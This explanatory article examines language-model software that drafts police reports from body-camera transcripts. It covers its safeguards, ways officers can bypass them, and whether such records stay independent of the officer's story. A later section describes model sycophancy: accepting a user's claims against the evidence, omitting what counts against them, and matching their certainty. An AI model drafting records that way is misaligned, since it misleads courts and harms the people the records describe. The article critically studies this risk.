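# Language models that draft police reports and other official records, and the risk that the record repeats its author's story

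## What police reports are used for and how software drafts them

A police report is an officer's record of an event such as an arrest, a reported crime or a car crash. Part of it is boxes and codes for names, times and offences, and the rest is the narrative, which tells the story of the event in free text. Since 2024, some American police departments have used a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write the first draft of the narrative, usually from the audio of the officer's body camera. The officer edits and signs the draft, and so remains the report's author in the sense that matters in court, as the official who answers for its contents even if the software wrote the words.

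A police report is an official record, a document that a public body keeps and that others rely on as an account of what happened. Doctors and social workers now use similar software to draft other official records, such as clinical notes and child protection files. Courts and investigators treat such records as evidence. A record that only repeats its author's side of the story is weaker evidence than it looks, and a language model working from an officer's words may produce such a record in fluent, neutral-sounding prose. An officer who reads the draft may also come to remember the event as the draft describes it.

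### Who relies on a police report

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo on report-writing software, the police report is generally the only written record of a significant encounter between an officer and a member of the public. Its first reader is normally the officer's supervisor. Prosecutors then use it to decide whether to charge someone and with what, and defence lawyers use it to cross-examine the arresting officer, according to the digital rights group EFF (2024). Judges rely on it early in a case to decide whether the police had sufficient grounds for an arrest and whether to hold the suspect before trial. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told the Associated Press that it is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees in a misdemeanour case (Murphy and O'Brien, *Cops are using AI to write reports*, 2024). Since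 most American criminal cases end in a plea bargain, often nobody questions the officer under oath.

A case may reach trial months or years after the incident, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that officers typically reread their own reports before they testify to get the details right. The report and the testimony may therefore not be independent evidence. Outside the criminal courts, insurers use reports to assess liability, and officials compile crime statistics from them. Investigators also study them when someone accuses an officer of misconduct, and the accused officer wrote one of the main documents in the file.

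### Language models, prompts and transcripts

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of text which words tend to follow which. It produces new text one word or part of a word at a time, computing a probability for every candidate and picking one. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts, and it can contain instructions, material to work from, or both. Products that draft reports from recordings generally use speech recognition software to turn the recording into a written transcript, then give the transcript to the language model, which never receives the sound.

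Mistakes in the transcript therefore pass into the draft. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by engineers at the police technology company Axon, lists common problems in transcribing body-camera audio: traffic noise, radio chatter, several people talking at once, and words credited to the wrong speaker. Crediting words to the wrong speaker is a particular problem in a police report, because "he pushed me first" means something different if the suspect said it rather than the victim. The Federation of American Scientists adds that transcription is less reliable for people who speak with an accent or in African-American Vernacular. It also describes a Utah officer whose camera picked up a film playing in the background, which reportedly led the software to write that the officer had turned into a frog.

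Language models can also produce false statements from a perfect transcript, which engineers call hallucinations. Axon's product manager, Noah Spitzer-Williams, told Murphy and O'Brien that the company limits these by turning down the model's "creativity dial". This is presumably the setting known as temperature, which controls how often the program picks a word other than the most probable one. Suppose that after the words "the man then" a model gives "ran" a probability of 60 percent and "walked" 30 percent. At a high setting, the draft will sometimes have "walked". At the lowest setting, it will always have "ran", even if the man walked. Turning the dial down makes drafts more repeatable and probably removes the wilder inventions, but it doesn't remove errors that sound likely. This setting therefore can't guarantee that "every draft reflects only the evidence and the officer's narration"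 with creativity off, as the product card for Axon's *Draft One* claims.

### From body camera to signed report

Axon makes the Taser and is the dominant American supplier of body cameras. It unveiled Draft One, the best-documented product of this kind, in April 2024, and according to Futurism the software then ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4. Kulkarni and colleagues describe how it works, and the March edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) supplies the detail:

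1. The officer stops recording, and the camera uploads the audio to Axon's evidence storage. The officer can request a draft about five minutes later.
2. Speech recognition software makes the transcript.
3. The officer selects the recording and enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer also picks a length, from around 200 words up to 800.
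4. The system passes the transcript to the language model together with a prompt that Axon's engineers wrote. The prompt contains detailed instructions on quality and safety, which Kulkarni and colleagues do not reproduce.
5. The model returns a draft, with a bracketed INSERT placeholder wherever the narrative needs something that the transcript lacks.
6. The officer replaces the placeholders, makes any other edits, types his or her name under a statement of responsibility, and submits the report or copies it into the department's own records system.

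Murphy and O'Brien describe an Oklahoma City sergeant, Matt Gilmore, who had spent nearly an hour searching for suspects with a police dog. Writing the report on such a search normally took him another 30 to 45 minutes. Draft One produced this one in eight seconds, and included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which Gilmore did not remember hearing.

The placeholders mark gaps, such as an action that nobody described aloud, and they require the officer to edit the draft, since the system won't accept a report that still contains one. Kulkarni and colleagues present them as a remedy for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. But they don't help if the model fills a gap with a plausible sentence, because no bracket then shows the officer that information is missing.

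By default, Axon's software writes in the first person ("I did this"), so the draft is in the officer's voice before the officer has written anything. In the default statement above the signature, the officer vouches for the report as "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events", even though the software drafted the text from a transcript.

The engineers kept the entries in step 3 out of the model's input because labels such as "felony" and "sexual offense" would strongly suggest what sort of story to write. Kulkarni and colleagues write that the details "do not play any role in generating the draft", so that the draft reflects the transcript and avoids conclusory statements about the suspect. The entries' visible effect is to enforce the department's own limits. If the chief has barred the software from felony cases, an officer who enters "felony" gets no draft.

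### What has changed since the 2025 paper

The paper describes a system with a fairly clean input, the transcript of a recording. Axon has since expanded what the software accepts. An officer can now combine several recordings in one draft, including footage from colleagues' cameras if the department allows it. Before the draft appears, the officer can also dictate or type additional details, which Axon suggests treating as "an informal memo for your eyes only". The software works these details into the narrative along with the transcript but does not store what the officer entered. Departments can also let officers generate a report from their own narration, without a recording.

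According to the May edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software now analyses the transcript first and lists suggested details for the officer to supply before it writes anything. For departments that use Axon's own records system, the draft also uses whatever the officer has typed into the report's other fields, and Axon recommends completing all of them beforehand. This seems at odds with the separation that the engineers described a year earlier, because the fields of a police report commonly include the offence and the suspect's name. Axon does not explain whether it withholds any of these fields from the model. If it does not withhold them, the officer's classification of the event may now reach the draft through them.

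Axon's drafting software does not use video. The company experimented with describing the picture as well as the sound, but its chief executive, Rick Smith, told Murphy and O'Brien that some of the results were insensitive, if not "overtly racist", and Axon dropped the idea for the time being. In May 2026 it was still warning officers that a draft cannot include anything that nobody said aloud. Some other companies' products do analyse video, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Axon's engineers built the system so that they could swap one language model for another, and the company's 2026 guides do not name the current one.

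Because the software drafts only from speech, Axon's guide also advises officers to describe aloud what they observe and what they are deciding, on the way to a call, at the scene and afterwards. It advises them to repeat what members of the public tell them, because the camera picks up the wearer's voice best. If a conversation is in a language the software does not support, the officer should translate aloud, and the draft will use that translation. This advice is a sensible way to get a fuller transcript, but it means that a good share of what the transcript contains about other people may be the officer's rendering of them. A suspect who is silent, speaks quietly or speaks an unsupported language such as Vietnamese contributes very little directly.

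Axon also plans to have Draft One learn from each department's editing habits. Its *Detailed Description of Use Case* explains that software will compare drafts with finished reports and keep only the rules that appear in more than 60 percent of a department's pairs. Axon describes these rules as matters of style and formatting, but its examples include "preferred terminology", and in a police report the choice between "grabbed" and "guided" affects the meaning.

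### Which safeguards a department can switch off

Many of the checks on careless use that Axon advertises are settings, though both critics and supporters tend to describe them as features of the product. The table is based on the two 2026 editions of the guide.

| Safeguard | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| INSERT placeholders | The officer cannot submit the report while one remains | Axon lists no setting that removes it |
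| Signed statement | The officer types a name before submitting or copying the report | Always present, but the department can rewrite the wording |
| Block on felonies and arrests | The software produces no draft for these cases | On by default; the department can lift it |
| Block on other incident types, such as domestic disputes | The same | Off unless the department selects it |
| Planted errors | The officer must find and delete absurd sentences, for instance about a spy ring of trained squirrels | Off unless the department turns it on |
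| Minimum editing | The officer must change 10 to 40 percent of the words, or sees a warning | Off unless the department turns it on |
| Header or footer text | Can disclose that software drafted the narrative | Optional, and the officer can delete it |

Even the firmer safeguards can be partly bypassed. An officer using Axon's evidence site can copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the signature box appears. The minimum-editing rule counts moving words around as a change. The felony block depends on what the officer enters, and Axon evidently expects some officers to test it, since it points out that the audit trail (the stored log of who did what) will show when someone is blocked, changes the incident type and tries again. By default, users in a newly created role can read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot play the video or audio until an administrator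 permits it.

Departments have used this freedom in different ways. When Murphy and O'Brien reported on early adopters in August 2024, Oklahoma City was using Draft One only for minor incidents without an arrest, on the advice of local prosecutors. In Lafayette, Indiana, any officer could use it on any kind of case. Fort Collins, Colorado, also allowed it for all reports, though officers found that it worked badly in the noisy bar district. Someone who knows only that a department uses Draft One therefore knows little about which cases it is used for or what checks are running.

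### Recordings, dictation and general chatbots

Drafting from a recording is the most ambitious way to produce a police report with a language model, and it requires the least work from the officer. Its advantage as evidence is that the input includes what the suspect and witnesses said, not just the officer's account, as far as the microphone and speech recognition software captured their words. A lawyer can later compare the report with the recording and see what the draft left out.

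Other products draft the report from what the officer tells them. The Federation of American Scientists describes some systems in which the officer types in the relevant facts and others in which the officer answers the software's questions aloud. Everything in the draft then comes from one person's memory or from the model. This is closer to traditional report writing than drafting from a recording is, because the officer has to recall the event before reading any machine-written version of it. But the finished report may look just like one drafted from a recording, and a reader who mistakes it for one will give it too much weight. Draft One now lets an officer generate a report from a recording, from narration, or from both.

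An officer can also paste notes into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some already do this with free public tools, which may use the notes to train later models and so leak confidential details. The officer also writes the prompt, and nothing prevents them from asking the chatbot to make the grounds for a search sound stronger. A public chatbot has no placeholder check and leaves no entry in the department's audit trail. Axon (2024) claims in a marketing sheet that Draft One "sticks to the facts within the transcript" while consumer chatbots speculate. The company has an obvious interest in this comparison, and its claim about Draft One describes a design goal, but its point about control over the process is fair. Smith said during Axon's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that every police chief in a group he had just hosted used AI tools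 privately each day, while knowing that government data must stay out of them. Axon has since added a secure chatbot for use at work.

### How many departments use the software, and why

Nobody outside the companies knows how many police departments draft reports this way. Kulkarni and colleagues reported that 326 agencies were piloting Draft One in early 2025. That was under 2 percent of the more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States, though these range from village forces to the New York Police Department. That June, Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a brief from a network of reform-minded prosecutors, concluded that there was no way to establish how many departments were using such software.

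Figures from 2026 point to rapid growth in police use of AI, but none of them measures how many agencies use it to draft reports. On its May 2026 earnings call, Axon told investors that nearly all large American police agencies now include AI in their purchases and that its revenue from AI products had grown more than 700 percent in a year, from a small base. Those products include much more than Draft One. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* states that more than 500 agencies had gone live on Axon Assistant, a related tool in the body camera that translates conversations and answers questions about policy as well as helping with reports. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that 83 percent of the agencies at an April 2026 roundtable had formally deployed at least one AI tool, but agencies that attend a roundtable on AI are unlikely to be typical.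 A broader survey by the software vendor PowerDMS, *AI in Public Safety* (2026), points to a lower level of use. Of the 1,975 people it surveyed in policing, prisons, emergency dispatch, and fire and ambulance services, 22.8 percent said they had used AI to support operations.

Large departments appear to be buying this software quickly, while many of the rest have yet to try it. In January, Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) described pilots from California to Hawaii. In September, Jones's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (2026) found a "small but growing number" of departments in that state using the software. McWhinney's *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (2026) reported that the city's police had asked vendors for information in July and were still considering a purchase in October. Roughly three quarters of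 American agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and few of those have anyone on staff who could evaluate the software.

Departments most often say they use the software to save time. A survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists found that 62 percent of officers spend more than two hours a day on reports and 14 percent spend more than four. Kulkarni and colleagues write that reports take up to 40 percent of working time, but their source dates from 1992. Staff shortages make the problem worse. In the podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a speaker who lectures to police executives at the FBI National Academy recalled that their puzzlement about the technology quickly turned to excitement, at a time of rising call volumes and staffing pressure after the protests of 2020. Axon markets its software as a remedy, noting on its product card that eight officers who each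 save an hour add up to one extra shift. Studies have reached conflicting results on whether the software saves officers any time.

Staff shortages cannot fully explain why departments buy the software, because fully staffed departments, such as the one in Portage, Michigan, buy it too. Portage's assistant chief, Mike Collier, said in Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) that Draft One was saving hours and letting officers do more in the community. Collier also thought it was improving the officers, who now arrive at a scene "verbalizing their observations", and that this makes the reports more accurate. It does make the reports fuller, but the added material is the officer's own commentary, spoken into the recording from which the software will write the report.

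## What it means for a record to be independent

A prosecutor may think a body camera recording confirms a police report because the two agree, even if part of each came from the officer narrating for the camera.

A record is independent to the degree that it adds evidence of its own instead of repeating another source or serving its author's interest. Independence from a recording is easiest to test one detail at a time, by asking whether the report would have read differently if the fact had been different but the recording had stayed the same. An officer's observation that a driver smelled of alcohol passes this test, because it did not come from the audio. A remark that the software took from the transcript fails if the officer approved it without remembering it. The test for the author's interest is whether an officer with nothing at stake would have described the event in the same way.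 A report that an officer writes from memory after a disputed use of force may take nothing from the camera recording but still be strongly influenced by the officer's wish to keep the job.

A second source adds less evidence the more it copies the first. Suppose a court wants to know whether a suspect made a threat, and starts with even odds. The transcript and the officer's memory are each right nine times in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the transcript contains the threat, the odds become 9 to 1. If the officer separately remembers it, they become 81 to 1. If the officer only signed what was in the transcript, they stay at 9 to 1. If the officer adopts the draft's version half the time and otherwise relies on memory, the odds rise to only about 16 to 1, but a reader who takes the report for a separate source still thinks they are 81 to 1.

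### Accuracy, completeness, tone and wording

A record can become more accurate and less independent at the same time. In *Law and (rec)order*, Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020) fitted 97 students with chest cameras, showed them a theft in a bar in virtual reality and asked them a week later for a police-style statement. About half watched their own footage before finishing the statement, and the rest watched a nature documentary. Those who saw their footage reported more details than the other group (43 to 48 on average, against 32) and got more of them right (about 98 percent, against about 90 percent). But only 4 percent of their correct details were things the camera had not recorded, compared with 8 percent in the other group.

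Part of that drop is arithmetic, since the footage added so many on-camera details to the total. But participants who wrote a first version and then watched their footage also deleted an average of 2.3 correct details from that version, though the number varied widely. The comparison group deleted almost none. Adams and colleagues found that the camera had not recorded the deleted details, and they call the effect "camera conformity". The revised statements described the theft better but added less to what the video showed.

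Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Two bystanders who both stood too far away can each be wrong without having influenced the other.

A record's independence is also separate from its completeness. A full transcript includes everything audible in a recording but adds no new evidence. An officer's one-line note that a driver's pupils were dilated may be the only evidence of its kind, even though it leaves out almost everything else about the stop. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, stresses that cameras miss much of what an officer experiences, such as smells or a sense of whether someone was frightened or hostile.

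Neutral prose can conceal a lack of independence. A calm, even-handed report may rest entirely on one officer's word, while an angry neighbour's partisan statement may still add evidence because the neighbour saw the fight from a different place. Neutral wording can also remove evidence. Resch writes in *Generative Suspicion*, a guide for defence lawyers, that report-writing systems replace certain words with "more objective" alternatives, so the words people actually used may never reach the official record.

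Officers can write a report themselves without making it an independent record. An officer who watches the footage twice and then describes it in original prose adds nothing to the footage. Very little is lost, however, if an officer dictates an account from memory and software corrects the grammar. Stanley, who opposes AI-drafted reports, would accept something close to this kind of dictation, provided that the department keeps the audio of the officer's account.

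### The argument in premises

The body camera video and the officer's memory are two pieces of evidence, Stanley argues, but if the report is a machine's summary of the video, what remains is "one, plus a derivative summary of it". That version concerns drafts made from recordings. A fuller version, which also covers drafts made from what an officer types or dictates, has four premises:

1. A police report has value as a separate source, because it preserves what the officer perceived and remembered. This would be false if reports had never contained much beyond stock phrases, or if everyone who relied on a report checked the recording anyway.
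2. Drafts show conformity to the author: they tend to state events as the officer sees them where the evidence is silent, ambiguous or contrary. One reason to expect this is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to fit its output to the user's views at the expense of accuracy. The premise would be false if drafts of the same event came out the same whatever the officer had said or typed about it.
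3. Officers who read a draft absorb some of it. Psychologists call this memory contamination, a change in what a witness remembers caused by information met after the event. The premise would be false if officers who had read a draft later remembered the event no differently from officers who had not.
4. Review does not undo either effect. This would be false if officers reliably deleted what they had not perceived, restored what the draft left out and corrected passages that favoured them.

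If all four premises are true, the finished report adds less evidence than it seems to. The conclusion still holds if one of the two middle premises is false, because either conformity to the author or memory contamination is enough to reduce independence when review fails. But the first premise must be true, because a report can't lose independence if it never worked as a separate source.

The words "than it seems to" assume that readers don't know where each sentence came from. A prosecutor who knew which sentences came from the transcript, which from the officer's notes and which from neither could discount them accordingly. Good disclosure could therefore make the conclusion false even if every premise were true, though it would not recover the missing evidence.

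### Why limiting one influence increases the other

The officer and the draft can influence each other. Product designs that limit influence in one direction tend to increase it in the other.

When software drafts a report only from the recording, the officer cannot choose the facts by typing them in, but reads a fluent first-person account before writing down any recollection. In the interview and typed-facts systems that the Federation of American Scientists describes, the officer supplies the facts before reading the draft. The draft then mostly repeats what the officer already believed, so it contains less that could contaminate anyone's memory, but the model has no other version of events to work from.

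The effects of the two designs overlap somewhat. Officers can shape a recording by narrating into it, and a model that works from dictation can still add a detail that the officer reads and later remembers. Draft One's option of combining a recording with details the officer adds may bring in both influences at once. The officer's framing enters the text while the officer picks up details from the transcript, and the finished narrative does not separate the two.

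Which influence does more harm depends on what happens to the case. Stanley points out that the footage will remain available, while memory is fleeting. Someone can compare a slanted draft with the video a year later, but nobody can recover what an officer remembered before reading the draft. That is a good reason to get the officer's account first, but it assumes that somebody will eventually make the comparison. Ferguson warns in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that because plea bargaining settles more than 95 percent of American cases, there may never be a chance to check whether the report described the scene accurately. In a shoplifting case that ends in a quick plea, the officer's slant is likely to be as permanent as a lost memory. After a police shooting, investigators will almost certainly study the footage, so protecting the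 officer's memory matters more.

### Hard cases

Suppose two officers respond to the same fight, and each signs a report that software drafted from the same audio. If the reports agree on every point, that shows the software is consistent, but it adds almost no evidence about the fight beyond the audio.

Courts dealt with near-identical police accounts long before software could write them. According to Criminal CPD's *Cut and Paste Credibility Evidence* (2016), officers in the 1953 English case *Regina v Bass* produced almost identical accounts of an interview with a suspect and denied copying under cross-examination. Mr Justice Byrne thought collaboration was the better explanation, and saw nothing wrong with two people checking afterwards that they had a correct version. British and Canadian authorities no longer consider it proper for officers to make their notes together, according to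 Blue Line, a Canadian police magazine. In an English judgment quoted in the barristers' magazine Counsel, the court distinguished innocent contamination from deliberate collusion but accepted that the two may be hard to tell apart in a particular case. In *R. v. C.G* (2021), the Ontario Court of Appeal recommended calling the innocent kind "inadvertent tainting", because "collusion" suggests a conspiracy. That term fits the two officers at the fight fairly well, since both can truthfully deny having conferred even though their reports are largely one source.

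Similar wording is an unreliable sign of this, though. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) gives 42 examples of how language models could affect cases in England and Wales. In one, several officers write formulaic statements about an incident, a model makes them nearly identical, and a defence barrister compares two of them and suggests collusion. But the officers may have remembered the incident separately and share only the prose. Conversely, a 200-word draft and an 800-word draft of one recording might look like separate accounts. To judge whether two reports are independent, a lawyer needs to know what went into each. Calder and colleagues add that if the prompts are unavailable, a court may question whether a statement gives the officer's version of events or that of a vulnerable witness.

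A different problem arises when an accurate draft includes something the officer never noticed. Sergeant Gilmore's draft in Oklahoma City mentioned the colour of the suspects' car, which was plainly useful for finding it. But some legal questions depend on what the officer knew at the time. Stanley imagines an officer who searches someone without probable cause, the justification that American law generally requires, and whose software then picks up a background remark that would have supplied it. Even though the draft reproduces the remark correctly, a sentence beginning "I heard" would be false and would make an unlawful search look lawful. "The recording contains" would keep the remark without claiming that the officer heard it. An honest officer may not be able to say which wording is right, because after reading the draft it is hard to tell whether one heard the remark and forgot it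 or never heard it at all.

When a draft corrects an officer's honest mistake, the report becomes more accurate but can lose evidence that the officer made the mistake. If an officer remembers a suspect saying "I hit him" and the recording has "he hit me", the officer's version should not prevail. In the virtual reality experiment, participants who watched their footage made about 16 changes to their first statements on average, against about one in the comparison group, and roughly four fifths of those 16 were improvements. But an officer who misremembers a suspect's words may also be wrong about things that only the officer saw, and a defence lawyer would want to ask about them. If the officer wrote down a recollection before seeing the draft, both versions survive. Otherwise the mistake can disappear without anyone, including the officer, learning that it occurred.

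### What officers leave out and add without software

Studies that compare interviews with the written versions suggest that officers' own writing is far from a faithful record. Milne, Nunan and colleagues (2022), in *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, compared 15 recorded witness and victim interviews from two British police forces with the statements that officers wrote by hand and the interviewees signed. Every statement contained errors, most commonly omissions. In the median case, about two thirds of the details matched, with a range of 19 to 87 percent. Thirteen of the 15 statements also contained information that the interviewee had never mentioned, and in one statement such information made up a fifth of the details.

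In several of the examples that Milne and colleagues give, the officer's written statement makes the witness sound more useful to a prosecutor. "Few of the lads" became a "gang of youths". A witness who couldn't hear what people were saying became one who recalled the conversation. Officers left out a remark about not having seen any damage, and added an assurance that nothing had obstructed the witness's view. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't establish how often the errors favoured the prosecution. The sample is also small, consists mostly of theft cases and dates from a 2001 evaluation. But the officers knew they were being recorded, so their ordinary statements may have been worse.

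Milne and colleagues review earlier studies with similar findings. In one, thirteen American investigators took notes during a mock interview, and their reports omitted 68 percent of what the witness had told them. Two fifths of the missing information was relevant to the crime. In another, on police interrogations, the written reports accounted for 24 percent of the words spoken by either side.

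A record of an interview is especially likely to leave out what the interviewer said. In Israel, Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2000), in *Accuracy of investigators' verbatim notes of their forensic interviews*, compared audiotapes of 20 interviews with alleged child abuse victims with the investigators' supposedly verbatim notes. The notes left out a quarter of the relevant details the children gave and 57 percent of what the interviewers said. The researchers also sorted the interviewers' utterances by type, from open invitations to more direct questions. The notes attributed only 44 percent of the children's details to the right type of utterance, and the errors tended to overstate how many open questions the interviewers had asked. Since open questions are generally considered best practice, this made the interviews look better than they were.

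Suspects' statements show a similar pattern. Jonsson and Linell (1991), in *Story generations*, compared the stories that emerge in interrogations about fraud, theft and shoplifting with those in the written reports. *On being heard in court trials and police interrogations*, a thesis based on 30 taped interrogations of suspects, found that the police supplied a considerable part of the information in what reads as the suspect's story. Diepeveen (2025), in *Who said what?*, found that Norwegian reports still tend to understate how much police shape and rephrase a suspect's account. Van Charldorp (2014), in *What happened?*, followed 11 interrogations into the police record and found the written stories more factual, precise and intentional than the spoken ones. The last change could matter a good deal, since intent can decide which offence a prosecutor charges.

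These studies concern what somebody else told an officer, so they are a good baseline for software that drafts witness statements but a rougher one for software that drafts an officer's own account of an arrest. Some of the human and machine errors are very similar. Milne and colleagues found "brown hair" among the invented details. Calder and colleagues report that ADA, a prototype that Hertfordshire Constabulary tried for drafting witness statements, described "a woman of average height and brown hair" when nobody in the interview had described her. The evaluators of ADA compared human and machine statements, but from different interviews, so their work can't show whether people or software distort more.

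Software that starts from a full transcript could well omit less than an officer who is listening, asking questions and taking notes at once. But different officers bring different assumptions to their writing, while one model used by hundreds of departments may make the same kind of mistake in all of them, a pattern that would be hard to see in any single report.

### Ferguson's "generative suspicion"

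In a 2025 law review article, Andrew Ferguson coined the term "generative suspicion" for what happens when software helps write the grounds for a stop or an arrest. American law requires reasonable suspicion for a stop and probable cause for an arrest. If a language model supplies some of the facts in the report, or wording that makes them sound sufficient, then part of the suspicion comes from the model's predictions about what such reports usually contain. Mary Fan, reviewing the article for the online law journal Jotwell, singles out timing. For instance, the lawfulness of a search may depend on whether the officer saw a weapon before or after starting it, and a smoothly written sentence can blur the order.

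Ferguson also argues that the work of writing has value. As Stanley explains it, having to write down the reasons for a search reminds officers that the law limits their power, and supervisors who read those reasons can spot officers who don't understand the limits. The prospect of paperwork may also discourage an officer from making a doubtful arrest.

Fan asks how much this differs from what police already do. Lawyers have long read reports that sound much the same, because officers paste in stock paragraphs and change the names and dates, and Ferguson accepts that much report writing is filling in forms with drop-down menus. An officer who pastes in an old paragraph is probably not reflecting on the limits of police power. The point about discouraging arrests depends on the software saving time, but a randomised trial in one department, cited by Stanley, found that officers with the software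 wrote their reports no faster.

The baseline is a weaker objection to Ferguson's concern about where the facts come from. An officer who pastes in a stock paragraph has at least chosen it, and a defence lawyer who has read dozens of that department's reports will probably recognise it. A language model can put an equally standard assumption into a new sentence that fits the particular arrest, so it looks like something the officer saw.

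## Sycophancy: does the model follow the officer's version?

An officer can get a favourable report without asking for one. The officer's version of events can reach the draft through words spoken for the camera, details typed in beforehand, requests to revise, the software's use of the first person, and the omission of whatever the microphone did not pick up. Even a neutral model could write a one-sided report if its source material were one-sided, and a model that tends to please its user would make all of this worse.

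### Five routes into the draft

In an invented example, an officer looking for someone who has been trying car doors stops a man outside a closed shop. The officer tells him to take his hands out of his pockets, and he answers, "I'm getting my phone." The officer says "stop resisting" twice. The man says, "I'm not, my arm doesn't bend that way." A little later the officer says, "He pulled away from me." The transcript contains nothing else, so it doesn't show whether the man tried to break free or the officer twisted a bad shoulder.

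The words "stop resisting" show that the officer gave an order, and perhaps that the officer thought the man was resisting. A draft that reads "I told him to stop resisting, and he replied that his arm did not bend that way" reports only what was said, while "he continued to resist" states as fact something the order doesn't establish. Officers may say the words sincerely or because the camera is running, and the transcript looks the same either way. The later remark, "he pulled away from me", already describes the event as a report would, and the software receives it as part of the recording.

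Suppose the officer also uses Draft One's option to type in details and adds that the man tensed up and reached for his waistband. The officer was there and may well be right. But "he reached for his waistband" will appear among sentences from the transcript with nothing to show that the officer added it after the arrest, and the man's remark about his phone may then look like an excuse. Loaded wording can enter the report the same way. Calder and colleagues warn that a model may repeat victim-blaming language that officers use.

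An officer using a general chatbot can also ask for another version. The request "Make it clearer that he was resisting" contains no new fact, so a model that complies has to make the account clearer some other way, perhaps by choosing stronger verbs or cutting the man's reply. After three or four rounds, the text may reflect the requests more than the transcript. Calder and colleagues raise a similar problem with witness statements, where repeated redrafting can suggest that the police influenced the witness's account.

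Writing in the first person has a less obvious effect. The officer's claims can appear as plain narration ("he pulled away from me"), while the man's have to be attributed to him ("he stated that his arm did not bend that way"). Officers who write their own reports do this too, and a report is supposed to give the officer's point of view. But a model writing as "I" may also add unmentioned perceptions that usually go with such a story, like "I felt him tense".

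The microphone also didn't pick up the angle of the man's arm or who moved first. An open palm or a flinch makes no sound, but the microphone can pick up an officer describing it. If the draft has a placeholder at that point, the officer fills it in, and the reader gets only the officer's version of what happened. Or the model may fill the gap with a plausible link, such as "he pulled his arm free, so I handcuffed him".

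Only some of this is sycophancy. One way to distinguish it from the effect of one-sided input is to keep the material the same and change only which person is identified as the user. If the draft changes, the model is responding to who the user is; otherwise, the slant was already in the material.

### An agent, ChatGPT and one sentence

In one real case, from immigration enforcement in Chicago, the software was given little more than an officer's own description. Federal judge Sara Ellis described the case in a footnote to *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, her November 2025 ruling explaining why she had restricted the force that federal agents could use against protesters, journalists and clergy. Body camera footage from 3 October showed an agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, then asking it to compile a narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that producing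 use-of-force reports this way makes agents even less credible and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

Some of the inaccuracies were serious. One agent reported that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", but the video showed them standing at least 30 feet away when agents first used force. In another neighbourhood, agents reported that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them, but the footage showed agents taking a protester's bike and throwing it aside. People can write such reports without ChatGPT, and Ellis did not find that it had written either one, or that the agent recorded using it had submitted the text it produced.

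The ruling no longer has legal force. In March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated the injunction in its own *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026) decision, because the case appeared moot and the order was too broad. The plaintiffs had dropped the case, so no higher court could decide whether Ellis was right to find the government's witnesses, in the appeals judges' words, "categorically not credible". The judges warned later courts against adopting her findings without more detailed analysis. The footnote is therefore a judge's description of one video, with an untested suggestion about what it might explain.

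In Lauer's *ICE agents using AI 'may explain the inaccuracy of these reports'* (2025), the criminologist Ian Adams called the agent's method of giving ChatGPT a brief sentence and images "the worst of all worlds." Courts ask whether force was objectively reasonable and rely heavily on the perspective of the particular officer in that situation, so the report needs to include what the officer perceived and thought. A brief sentence can't hold much of this, so ChatGPT has to make up the rest, most likely from what use-of-force reports usually contain. The images may not help much because, as Ferguson told Lauer, there are many ways to describe a facial expression and different AI systems give very different results.

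Small changes in wording can matter a lot in these reports. Under the Customs and Border Protection policy that Ellis describes, agents may use pepper spray to make someone comply only if the person offers at least "active resistance", meaning physical effort against the agent's control. Merely failing to cooperate is "passive resistance". In the invented stop, changing "he did not put his arm behind his back" to "he actively resisted" would move the man from passive to active resistance.

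None of this reveals whether ChatGPT favoured the agent's version over another, because the agent apparently gave it no other.

### Agreement, perspective, omission and certainty

Researchers use the word sycophancy for several kinds of behaviour. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) studies the factual kind, in which a model endorses a claim because the user seems to believe it, even though the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement sycophancy (overly agreeable or flattering output) from perspective sycophancy (excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint). A model can mirror a viewpoint without endorsing anything, for instance by describing a news story in the terms a conservative reader would use.

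*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) lists certainty matching and omission of relevant concerns among the ways a model can agree too readily. The table applies these ideas to the invented stop.

| Form | What the model does | Possible result in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Accepts the user's claim against the evidence | "He gave no explanation", because the officer typed that he gave none |
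| Perspective | Frames events from the user's side | "I gained control of his arm", where the man might have said the officer twisted it |
| Omission | Leaves out what counts against the user | The remark about his arm is missing |
| Certainty matching | Takes over the user's confidence | "He reached for his waistband", without "appeared to", because the officer sounded sure |

Agreeing with the user is often correct. If the man did pull away, a draft that includes this is accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. That rule is sensible for trivia questions but hard to apply to an arrest, because often nobody can establish whether the officer's claim was true.

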